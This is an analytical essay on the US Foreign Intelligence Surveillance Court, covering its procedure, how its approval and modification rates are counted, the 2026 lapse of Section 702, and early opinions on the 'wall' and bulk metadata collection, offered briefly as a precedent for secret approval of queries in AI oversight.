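# The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as a Precedent for Secret Approval of Queries

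## How the court works and what it approves

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is a US federal court in Washington, D.C., that rules on the government's requests to gather foreign intelligence through wiretaps, searches and similar means, mostly inside the United States or against Americans. Congress created it in 1978. Its hearings are closed and usually ex parte, meaning the judge hears only the government's side. Critics call the court a rubber stamp, which its judges deny.

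The dispute over this court raises the general question of whether people who approve searches in secret, year after year, for the same applicant keep reading each request as closely as the first, or become readier to accept the applicant's facts or reading of the law. The same question now arises in the oversight of AI. Some checks on AI developers use confidential data, and somebody has to decide which questions an outsider may ask of that data and which answers may be released.

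### Why Congress created the court, and who sits on it

In 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate illegal activity and civil rights abuses by the intelligence agencies. Until then the executive branch had largely decided for itself when national security justified a wiretap. The committee recommended a law, and President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on 25 October 1978. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, traces the act to politically motivated abuses that came to light in the 1970s, such as the monitoring of activists.

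The court's remit was narrow at first. Robert Timothy Reagan (2023), in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation*, reports that in 1981 Attorney General William French Smith filed an application for a physical search and asked the court to deny it, arguing that the 1978 act covered only electronic surveillance. The court agreed and denied the application in its first public opinion. Congress later extended the remit to physical searches in 1994, to devices that record who calls whom and certain business records in 1998, and to "any tangible things" after the attacks of September 2001. The 2001 law also loosened the test for a FISA order. Foreign intelligence previously had to be "the purpose" of the surveillance, but now it only had to be "a significant purpose".

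Eleven judges sit on the court today, up from seven in 1978. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses them from the federal district judges, so each was nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate as a district judge, but not for this court. They serve part-time, for at most seven years. They must come from at least seven federal judicial circuits, and at least three must live near Washington to handle emergencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Current and Past Members* (2026) shows three judges leaving in May 2026 and three arriving, with Carl Nichols taking over as presiding judge.

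This turnover limits how accustomed any one judge can become to the applicant. But until 2009 the court had its rooms in the headquarters of the Department of Justice, whose lawyers bring the applications, according to a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee from Reggie Walton (2013), then the presiding judge.

Appeals go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, whose three judges the Chief Justice also appoints for seven years. The government is usually the only party, so usually only it can appeal, and it has no reason to appeal when it wins. The Court of Review mostly reviews refusals, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. It did not hear its first case until 2002, when it threw out limits the FISC had placed on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators.

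Companies and defendants sometimes challenge approvals. A company that receives an order to hand over data can contest it. Yahoo refused to comply in 2007 and lost the following year, while a provider whose name is still secret won changes to its instructions in 2022 and kept them on appeal. Prosecutors who want to use FISA evidence must notify the defendant, who can then raise the matter in an ordinary court. But most approvals are never challenged, so a wrongful approval is less likely to be corrected than a wrongful refusal.

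### One application, from draft to order

If the FBI believes that a person in Chicago is working for a foreign intelligence service and wants to listen to that person's calls, lawyers at the Department of Justice draw up an application. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what it must contain: the target's identity or a description, a sworn statement of the facts behind the government's belief, the kinds of communication the government seeks, and how long the surveillance will last. The application also needs minimization procedures, rules that limit how the agency keeps, uses and shares information about US persons (citizens, permanent residents and US organisations). The Attorney General must approve the application.

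At least seven days before it wants a ruling, the government first submits a draft application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. This draft, which Walton's letter also calls a "read copy", is complete except for the officials' signatures. One of the court's eleven judges is on duty each week. According to the court's website, its staff don't tell the government who the duty judge will be until the Friday before, when the deadline for the draft has passed, so that nobody can choose a friendly judge.

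A staff lawyer, whom the court calls a legal advisor, reads the draft and rings the Justice Department with questions about the facts or the law. According to Walton, staff lawyers and the government talk every day, mostly over secure telephone lines. The staff lawyer then writes an analysis for the judge that sets out the application's weaknesses and may recommend a hearing, a shorter authorisation or special reporting duties. The judge reads both documents and provisionally decides whether to approve the application, approve it with conditions, ask for more information, call in an outside lawyer (an amicus) or refuse. The staff lawyer can then tell the government what the judge has provisionally decided.

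The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes, or drop the matter. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final application, and the judge formally rules only on this version. Much of the argument is over by then, which is one reason the court's approval rate is so hard to interpret. At a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application appears with an agency witness who can speak to the facts, but nobody represents the person in Chicago.

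To grant the order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone or account to be monitored. Probable cause, which is also the standard for an ordinary search warrant, means a fair probability, well short of proof. The judge must base this finding on facts that the applicant has selected. The judge can shorten the order or attach conditions, and must give written reasons for a refusal. In an emergency, the Attorney General may begin the surveillance at once, provided that a judge is informed and an application follows within seven days.

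The court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, so the judge who hears a renewal request can read any earlier doubts. That judge also knows that a colleague approved the previous application. The court says its judges review renewals as carefully as first applications.

Most of its rulings are of this everyday kind. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, described them as basic decisions on whether to grant one specific request (MLex, 2026). Walton compared the procedure to that for criminal wiretaps, where the judge also hears only one side before ruling. The comparison is fair on that point, but criminal wiretaps serve prosecutions, in which a defence lawyer may later challenge the application, whereas most foreign intelligence is never used at a trial.

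### Approving rules and not targets

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allowed agencies to require American phone, email and internet companies to hand over the communications of targeted foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. Instead, the court reviewed a yearly certification from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, which set out the purposes of the surveillance and the rules for carrying it out. The purposes now include counterterrorism, intelligence on foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The rules cover how analysts pick targets, how agencies handle information about US persons, and how they may search what they have collected.

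The government usually filed a draft about a month ahead, and several staff lawyers reviewed it. The judge then checked the final package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, normally within 30 days. The judge also considered the agencies' record of compliance. Unlike in an individual case, the judge had to write an opinion whatever the outcome. If the judge found a defect, he or she would order the government to correct it within 30 days or not proceed.

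When the government sought to add the drug trade to the programme, the court held that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had set too low a standard for handling and searching information about US persons. The agencies amended their rules and the court approved them, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

The court did not rule on individual targets in any of this. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites ODNI's statistics, which put the number of targets in 2025 at an estimated 349,823. Agency officials chose all of them under the approved rules, without any finding of probable cause. The judge in the Chicago case decides whether the evidence against one person is good enough, while a judge reviewing a certification has to predict whether a set of rules will work when thousands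 of analysts apply them. To learn whether last year's rules worked, that judge must rely mainly on the government's own reports.

### Collection, rules for queries, single queries

Three separate things may need approval. The first is collection, or whether the agency may obtain the communications at all. The court decides this for one person in the Chicago case and for a whole programme under Section 702.

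A query is a search of data that an agency has already collected, or a computation run on that data. When a foreign target exchanges emails with an American, the American's messages are stored in the Section 702 databases too, and an analyst can look for them by searching for the American's name, phone number or email address, which is called a US-person query. The yearly certification had to include procedures for such searches, and the court reviewed them. It approved a standard for analysts to apply, broadly that a search should be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence.

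The court does not usually review a query for a particular American's name before an analyst runs it. At the FBI, a 2024 law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each such query, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the programme. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board count three reviews of each US-person query at the FBI, one beforehand and two audits afterwards. The FBI ran 7,413 of these queries in 2025, and only people working for the executive branch reviewed them individually.

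The main dispute in Congress is whether a judge should do this instead, and the courts have also taken up the question. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court held that a US-person query is itself a search under the Fourth Amendment. On that reasoning, the government needs court approval and probable cause for each query, unless an established exception applies. The case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

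There is also disagreement over what counts as a query. In March 2026 the FISC reportedly considered tools that let analysts search under a foreign target and then filter the results down to one American's communications. It held that the filtering makes the search a US-person query, which is subject to stricter limits. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays this from the New York Times without having confirmed it, and CyberScoop reported in the spring that the Justice Department was appealing. The definition matters because if a filter does not count as a query, nobody has to approve its use, however strict the approver is with the requests it receives.

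### The lapse of Section 702 and the attempts to renew it

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress had spent the spring passing short extensions. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, which would have required the FBI to give written statements for searches concerning Americans (ABC News, 2026). Congress then passed a 45-day extension. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, agreed to it in return for a push to declassify the court's March ruling (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). Democratic support for renewal then collapsed over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

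The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. Under a transition clause, any order in force at that time remains in effect until its own expiry date. The court had approved a one-year certification on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still comply during this period and can still take objections to the court, which can hold them in contempt if they defy it.

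When the privacy group EPIC sued in November for the text of a secret ruling, it said that ruling was now the only thing keeping the programme running. Senators had asked in April for the ruling to be published within 15 days. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, calculated that it was 72 days overdue on 28 November, when it was still secret.

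In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want this done before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act quickly, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702", as opponents hope it will. Wyden wants major reforms before any renewal. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress and 26 other groups ask congressional leaders to keep renewal out of the defence bill. The latest account, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*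 of 4 December, still treats the outcome as open, though its news from Congress dates from 18 November.

If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, as in the Chicago case. The court received 637 applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches in 2023 and 2024 together, so it could hardly handle some 350,000 targets a year. A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising the surveillance. Such an order would presumably leave the court out altogether.

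## What the approval figures show

Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies sent the FISC about 33,900 requests, and its judges refused eleven. Most accusations that the court is a rubber stamp rest on the resulting approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke (2014) reports these numbers in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* but argues that they prove much less than critics suppose.

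EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a compilation of the government's yearly reports, lists no refusals before 2003, by which time the court had received more than 15,000 applications. But this count omits some of the government's setbacks. The court refused to authorise a physical search in 1981, which is missing presumably because the yearly reports then covered only electronic surveillance. In 1997 the court declined to approve one application as drafted but allowed the government to amend it, which the government did not report as a denial. In 2002 the court approved two applications with changes, and these are counted as approvals even though the government appealed and called them partial denials.

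### The judges' reply

In July 2013 Walton told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 99% figure covered only final applications, and so left out the drafts that the government changed or dropped after hearing a judge's doubts. The court had only just begun to record how often this happened. In October Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 had been substantively changed because of the court's questions or actions. This count included changes to the information in the application or to the powers that the court granted, but not typing corrections. Walton thought the three months were typical, but added that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

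According to EPIC's list, the Justice Department reported 34 modifications in 1,588 applications for 2013, or about 2%. The share Walton reported is more than ten times as high. The department counts only changes made after the government has revised its drafts, and it leaves out cases where the government merely added facts.

Walton was counting changes to the government's applications, so one added fact about who uses a phone counts as much as the removal of a target. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, put it too strongly when he wrote in *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013) that the court "bounces" a quarter of the applications. He had long held that the court reads them with special care. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data were "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to, and he doubted that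 its objections were very forceful.

The same letters can also be read less favorably. Texas Public Radio (2013) cited Walton's remark that the court's staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week, and observed that critics could accuse the court of working too closely with them. The approval rate doesn't show whether a draft came back with more facts because the judge caught a weak case or because the court's staff helped the applicant write a passable one.

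Judge Boasberg gave a more concrete defence at a privacy conference in Washington in March 2026. He denied that the court was a rubber stamp and said that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them, MLex reported. Judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, or that a suspicious contact was not an innocent one. Those questions concern the facts on which probable cause depends. If they are typical, a substantial share of the changes concern the merits of the case.

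### The 2025 figures, counted both ways

In its yearly letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both its own count and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' count of the same year's work.

| Result in 2025 | Justice Department: final applications | Courts' office: proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved without modification | 242 (96.8%) | 157 (61.1%) |
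| Modified | 8 (3.2%) | 82 (31.9%) |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 (5.8%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1.2%) |

The court approved every application by the department's count, but the other count shows that 100 of 257 applications (39%) did not go through as the government had proposed them.

The department received rulings on 254 final applications. Four of these asked only for a physical search, so its figure for electronic surveillance excludes them, which explains part of the difference between the totals. The remaining difference of three matches the number of applications denied in full, which suggests that the government gave up those three at the draft stage and never filed them.

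The results differ because the Justice Department counts only changes to final applications, while the courts' office also counts changes to drafts. Suppose that in the Chicago case the FBI submits a draft application to monitor two phones, and the judge sees no good evidence that the suspect uses the second. The FBI's lawyers remove that phone from the final application, which the judge signs unchanged. The Justice Department records this as an approval without modification, but the courts' office records it as a partial denial.

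In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says modifications include a new reporting duty, a shorter period of surveillance, a changed description of the target or phone, and stricter or otherwise altered minimization procedures. A partial denial means that the court approved some targets, places or forms of collection and rejected others. Full denials include drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them as proposed. The office does not count a modification if the government only adds facts to its application and the proposed order stays the same. Walton did count such cases, so the share for 2025 would probably be higher than 39% by his definition.

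Even this fuller count can miss an important refusal. On 28 January 2025 the court denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or devices to be monitored (ODNI, *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). The denial probably concerned the one application for electronic surveillance that the courts' office listed as still pending at the end of 2024. If so, it is missing from the results for both years, because the office reported no full denials for 2024 and left the held-over application out of its 257 for 2025. In its letter, the Justice Department reported that the court took "final action" on that application but did not give the outcome.

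### Why the rise in denials after 2015 misleads

Until 2015, the only public figures came from the Justice Department. That year, the USA FREEDOM Act required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own. The office's first report, covering 8 June to 31 December 2015, showed 155 modifications to orders for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The Justice Department counted 80 for the whole year.

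EPIC's compilation switches in 2016 from the Justice Department's figures to those of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. In its table, modifications rise from 80 to 310 in a single year, and rejections from 5 to 34. Drafts that the government dropped were left out of the old figures but count as denials in the new ones, so a reader who misses the footnotes could mistake the change in counting for greater strictness by the judges. The Administrative Office also changed its own categories. Its report for 2015 included partial denials among the modifications, but its reports from 2016 onwards list them separately.

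Several readers drew the wrong conclusion from the figures. EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017) announced that scrutiny of applications had "increased substantially" in 2016, and that the court had denied more of them than in the previous 36 years. The following spring, The Washington Times (2018) reported a record number of rejections for 2017, with 26 full and 50 partial denials, compared with a total of 21 over the preceding four decades. *Contrary to Reports We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), from the national security blog emptywheel, disputed this. *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, likewise warned that the raw numbers offered little insight on their own. Both were right to object, because nobody knows how many drafts the government dropped in earlier years such as 1995,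 and without those counts we can't tell whether 2017 set a record.

Comparisons within the newer series are safer. In 2016 the court changed or refused, wholly or partly, 23% of 1,485 applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The share was between about 27% and 32% each year from 2017 to 2022, 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Boasberg's 20% is close to the 2024 figure for modifications alone, which was the latest available when he spoke.

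These numbers are not evidence that the judges have become more lenient since 2016. They are only weak evidence that the judges have become stricter, because the applications have changed too. The number of applications fell by more than four-fifths over the period, and the remaining ones may be the harder cases. A 2024 law also requires every application to disclose known facts that count against the government's case, which gives judges more to ask about.

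The Justice Department's older series shows that the share of applications the court modified is a poor measure of its strictness. The court modified between 3% and 5% of final applications each year from 2003 to 2007, but only two out of 2,082 in 2008. From 2009 to 2014 the share was between about 1% and 2%. It is much more likely that the government's drafts, or how officials recorded the changes, differed from year to year than that the judges almost stopped objecting in 2008 and then slowly started again.

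### Applicants who know what will pass

Clarke's explanation for the 99.97% approval rate begins with the applicant's incentives. An application takes up the time of lawyers and intelligence staff, and a refusal embarrasses people who must face the same judges again. In an ordinary lawsuit, parties who can foresee the result have reason to settle. An agency before the FISC has no opposing party to settle with, so it is better off not applying if it foresees a refusal.

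The government can predict the result unusually well, because it has applied tens of thousands of times and the court's staff tell it the judge's provisional view before it files. Clarke thinks this advance notice is why the approval rate is so close to 100%. It lets the government improve or drop doubtful applications. Otherwise, the government would presumably file some with an 80% or 90% chance of success and lose a few of them.

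If this is right, other one-sided procedures should have similar approval rates, and they do. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let investigators search a place and inform the owner later, and 527 of 528 requests to extend the delay. The rates are somewhat lower outside law enforcement. The US patent office granted 92% of 12,874 one-sided requests to re-examine a patent, and Connecticut courts granted 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases. Clarke considers the last two weaker comparisons because the other side can get a hearing later.

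James Carr, a former FISC judge, had instead attributed the court's high approval rate to the law's low standard of proof. Clarke replies that the rate should then be lower where applicants have more to prove. Yet judges also approve nearly all requests for delayed-notice warrants, for which investigators must justify both the search and the secrecy. This reply has some force, but it is not decisive, because applicants who know that the standard is higher will also send fewer and better cases, as Clarke's own argument implies, so approval rates would be similar whatever the standard.

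The comparisons undermine the idea that something is wrong with the FISC in particular, but they do not show that its review is good. Judges may be too trusting in all proceedings where they hear only one side, an objection that Clarke calls credible. Applicants for criminal wiretaps also have a reason to be careful even if the judge is not, because the wiretap may later be challenged at trial. Applicants to the FISC seldom face that risk, so two courts with the same approval rate may be approving applications of quite different quality.

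### Criminal wiretaps and ordinary search warrants

In a footnote to his July 2013 letter, Judge Walton wrote that courts had failed to authorise only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, a higher approval rate than the FISC's. Brenner complained that journalists had ignored this comparison. But the two rates are closer than either of them suggests. In EPIC's compilation, the FISC denied three of roughly 8,400 applications in those years, counting one partial denial, so both refusal rates are about 0.04%. The FISC looks stricter only if one also counts applications that the government withdrew, including eight in 2009 alone.

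Under the new counting method, the FISC has a higher denial rate than courts reviewing criminal wiretap requests. emptywheel's *Confirmed the FISA Court Is Less of a Rubber Stamp* (2017) compares the FISC's eight full denials among 1,485 applications in 2016 (about 0.5%) with two denials among 3,170 criminal wiretap requests (about 0.06%). However, the FISC figure includes drafts that the government dropped after a warning. According to Walton, other federal courts handle wiretap applications in much the same way, with drafts and informal exchanges. If the wiretap statistics omit drafts that prosecutors abandon, part of the difference again comes from the counting method.

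Brenner also asked how often judges change or refuse ordinary search warrants, which would be a more informative comparison, but in 2013 hardly anyone knew. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) have since provided an answer for Utah in *Unwarranted Warrants?*. They obtained 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 police officers filed through the state's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed the applications, approving over 93% at the first attempt and over 98% eventually.

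The study is valuable because the system recorded, to the second, when a judge opened and ruled on each application. The median review took three minutes. Judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it, more than 3,000 in all according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). An average adult reads about 238 words of non-fiction a minute, or roughly 700 words in three minutes. Judges know the standard wording and can skip much of it, but after allowing for the documents' length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. In a random sample of these, they found that some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence, and some contained significant errors that the judge had missed.

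Researchers who sat in on 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study measured a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds, so the speed is not an effect of the electronic system.

The Utah courts reject the findings. They told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that they had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to correct them. The courts' own data show an average of about twelve minutes per warrant. The two figures measure different things. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth, the average is twelve minutes and the median is three. The courts' figure may therefore be accurate even if judges spend very little time on the typical warrant. The complaint about inaccurate data is more serious,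 and the statement does not give enough detail to settle it.

The study lacks a small number of sealed warrants, and the researchers could read only the applications that judges had approved, so nobody can compare these with the refused ones. Some warrants went through several revisions. Within the same district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long. The differences in approval rule out the crudest version of the charge, that every judge signs whatever arrives.

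The Utah figures are only a warning for the FISC, because a Utah judge may get a request late at night and read it alone, whereas a FISC judge normally has a week and a staff lawyer's written analysis. But de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a judge may read more quickly when the request comes from a familiar officer who has proved reliable, and this would apply especially strongly to a court with a single regular applicant. They consider this influence likely but did not test it on the FISC. Researchers could not test it with the published statistics either, because the law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* to give the number of applications, their outcomes and the use of outside lawyers, but not how long a judge spent on each case.

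### What a rate near 100% can reveal

Suppose an agency wants to monitor 1,000 people. A strict judge would accept the evidence against 200 of them, and a lenient judge would accept it against 800. If the agency knows what its judge will accept, it sends only 200 applications to a strict judge or 800 to a lenient one, and the approval rate is 100% either way. The judges differ in how many applications the agency never sends, which a court cannot count.

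A high approval rate shows that the applicant has learned what the judge will accept, but it does not measure how much the judge will accept. The number of applications is not a reliable measure of this either, because it also depends on world events, budgets and whether the agency has an easier way to get the same information.

This matters particularly for the suspicion that judges become more deferential over time. If the strict judge gradually turns into the lenient one and the agency notices, the agency starts to send weaker cases, the judge approves them, and the approval rate stays the same. A court that became stricter would probably refuse more applications until its applicants adjusted, but a shift toward leniency would not show in the figures, since a rate of 99.97% has almost no room to rise. The FISC's long record of approvals is therefore what one would expect from either a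 careful court with a well-informed applicant or a court that stopped being careful years ago.

The draft-stage figures are more informative because they record disagreement before the applicant has adapted to the judge in that case. Between a quarter and two-fifths of applications were changed, which would be unlikely if judges signed without reading. The figures don't show how much the changes mattered or whether the facts in the applications were true. A judge may question an application closely and still approve it based on false statements, as auditors later found in FBI cases. Assessing the court's work requires comparing what it approved with the evidence.

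### How little of the surveillance the figures cover

All of these percentages concern requests that a judge considered individually, and the government now files far fewer of them. It filed 2,371 applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches in 2007, the year before Congress enacted Section 702, and 254 in 2025. ODNI estimates that the court's orders based on probable cause covered 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them US persons.

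Section 702 had some 350,000 targets in the same year, a fifth more than in 2024 and about 577 for every target whose case went before a judge. The court issued three orders on the programme's certifications in 2025, one of which refused the first drug-trade version. That approval rate of two out of three is far below any in the court's history of individual cases. But a single approval in March covered all the programme's older purposes for up to a year, and the approval rate does not measure how closely the judge examined the rules.

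## What released opinions show, and how open courts ruled on the same questions

A court can approve 99% of what it receives every year and still change what the law allows, because one approval may rest on a new reading of a single word in the statute. Any drift by judges toward the government's view of the law would appear in their written reasons, but outsiders could read almost none of these for most of the court's history. Donohue (2021), in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, counts more than 14,000 orders from 1978 to 2001 and only one opinion made public. The government had released six opinions before 2013. By the end of 2020 the total had risen to nearly ninety, largely because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's programmes in June 2013.

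Officials decide what to black out before publication, so the released opinions are not a random sample. But there are enough of them to compare the court's readings of the law over time, and to compare a few with open courts' rulings on the same questions.

### False statements, new limits and a reversal

In September 2000 the government admitted errors in some 75 FISA applications connected with major terrorist attacks on the United States. Lamberth (2002) described these errors in *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. The Justice Department was supposed to keep a "wall" between intelligence agents, who could use FISA wiretaps, and prosecutors, who could see only what a screener passed on. FBI agents had sworn that this separation existed when it did not. They had also left out a target's earlier relationship with the bureau, and the FBI's director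 had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation. In March 2001 the government reported similar misstatements in another series of applications. In those cases all the agents on both sides of the supposed wall belonged to the same squad, and the supervisor of both investigations did all the screening.

The court learned of these errors because the government admitted them, so it had apparently missed them when reading the applications. It called a special meeting and barred one FBI agent from submitting sworn statements to it. More than a year later, the judges had still not received an explanation.

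The Justice Department then asked the court to approve new rules under which prosecutors could advise the FBI on when to start, continue or expand FISA surveillance. All seven judges rejected that part of the request on 17 May 2002. FISA surveillance is easier to obtain than an ordinary wiretap and lasts longer, and the target usually never learns of it. The judges feared that prosecutors would use it when they lacked the evidence for an ordinary wiretap. They barred prosecutors from directing the surveillance and required that the department's intelligence lawyers be invited to prosecutors' meetings with the FBI.

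In the same opinion, Lamberth wrote that since 1979 the court had "accorded great weight to the government's interpretation of FISA's standards", though it kept the final decision for itself. The court thus acknowledged giving the government some deference on the law long before the disputes over bulk collection. The judges still refused something the government badly wanted, eight months after the attacks of September 2001.

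The government successfully appealed against a later order that imposed the same limits. *In re Sealed Case* (2002), decided by three judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, held that Congress had never forbidden the use of FISA to prosecute spies and terrorists. Prosecution could even be the main aim under the looser purpose test of 2001. The government still could not use FISA solely to punish past crimes, or to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to spying or terrorism. But the FISC was to judge the government's purpose by what senior officials stated. It could question those officials if it had doubts, but could not inquire into who had started the investigation. The judges added that the FISC "may well have exceeded" its constitutional powers by telling the Justice Department how to organise its work.

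The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and an association of defence lawyers filed briefs, which made the hearing less one-sided than usual. But neither brief defended the FISC's reasoning, which rested on its power to review minimization procedures. The government mainly argued that the law had never required a wall. It had not made this argument to the FISC, and as far as the Court of Review could tell, nobody had ever made it to any court or to Congress.

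The appeal judges told the FISC to grant the two disputed applications as submitted, so the Department of Justice could list both as approvals. The FISC had resisted the applications, and the higher court overruled it by relying on a law that Congress had just loosened. If familiarity alone made judges deferential, one would expect the FISC to have deferred to the government before the higher court did.

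### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call

After the 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications without going to the FISC. The agency also gathered metadata in bulk, which are records of who contacted whom and when, without the content. In 2004 the Justice Department began to move parts of this programme under FISA, which, according to Donohue, required "creative legal interpretations". Techdirt's *Declassified Opinion Shows The NSA Exploited Pen Register Statutes* (2013) called the result an after-the-fact search for permission.

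Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order*, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates to 14 July 2004. She applied the law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials but not the conversation. That law requires only a certification that the information is likely to be relevant to a terrorism investigation, not probable cause. Investigators normally attach a pen register to a suspect's line, but the NSA wanted metadata from an enormous volume of communications, most of them unrelated to terrorism.

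The judge first had to decide whether this was a pen register. She acknowledged that she was approving "an exceptionally broad form of collection", and that the older wording of the law might have led to the opposite result. But Congress had rewritten the definition in 2001, and she found that the new wording covered the NSA's method. She added that the court should resolve any ambiguity in favour of including it.

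The harder problem was relevance. The NSA planned to find unknown terrorists by contact chaining, in which an analyst starts with one suspicious account, lists every account that has been in touch with it, and then lists every account in touch with those. This works only if the agency already holds records of past contacts, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. The agency argued that analysts know terrorists' emails are in the mass of data but cannot know in advance where. The judge accepted that the NSA needed the whole collection to find the small part that mattered. In her view, the whole collection was relevant because "relevant" can cover material that may reasonably lead to something directly relevant. The law did not require a "tight fit" between the amount collected and the much smaller amount that would prove useful.

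To decide how broadly to read "relevant", the judge turned to Supreme Court cases on searches without individual suspicion. At one checkpoint, police had stopped 126 vehicles and arrested two drunk drivers. At another, near the Mexican border, officers had stopped about 146,000 vehicles and found deportable migrants in 171 of them, roughly one in 850. The Supreme Court had upheld both because the government's need was serious, the intrusion was small and the method was reasonably effective. The judge did not think the Fourth Amendment protected email metadata, but she applied the same balancing test and found that the NSA's plan passed.

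A driver leaves the checkpoint after a short stop, whereas the NSA would keep a record of everyone's contacts for later use. The judge answered that people would see only a small percentage of the data. Analysts could start a search from an account only if they had a reasonable articulable suspicion that it was linked to the groups under investigation. She tightened this rule so that an American's sermons or web posts could not be the only ground for suspicion if they were constitutionally protected speech. The NSA expected to pass about 400 accounts a year to the FBI and CIA, about a quarter of them associated with US persons.

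The argument's weakness is that it has no clear limit. On this reasoning, any large set of records is relevant if it contains something useful that an agency can find only by searching the whole set. Bank transfers and travel bookings would qualify as easily as emails. The rules for queries are then the main restraint on the government, and a judge does not apply those rules to each search.

Kollar-Kotelly wrote that courts should defer to the executive branch's "fully considered judgment" on threats and on the value of intelligence, both because of its constitutional role and because judges know less about the subject. The Attorney General, the directors of the NSA and FBI and the President's counsel had attended a briefing for the court. Although she had heard only one side, her opinion looks careful. She put two questions to the government in writing, and she was not persuaded by its claim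 that a judge could only check whether the certificate contained the right words. She also warned that her ruling should not serve as a precedent for collecting the full contents of communications in bulk.

### One sentence on relevance, and 34 approvals

The NSA could not have used the business records law to collect internet metadata, because service providers generally did not keep that data. Phone companies did keep call records. Kollar-Kotelly had noted in 2004 that Congress had adopted the same relevance standard for business records as for pen registers, so her reasoning was available when the government applied for bulk call records two years later.

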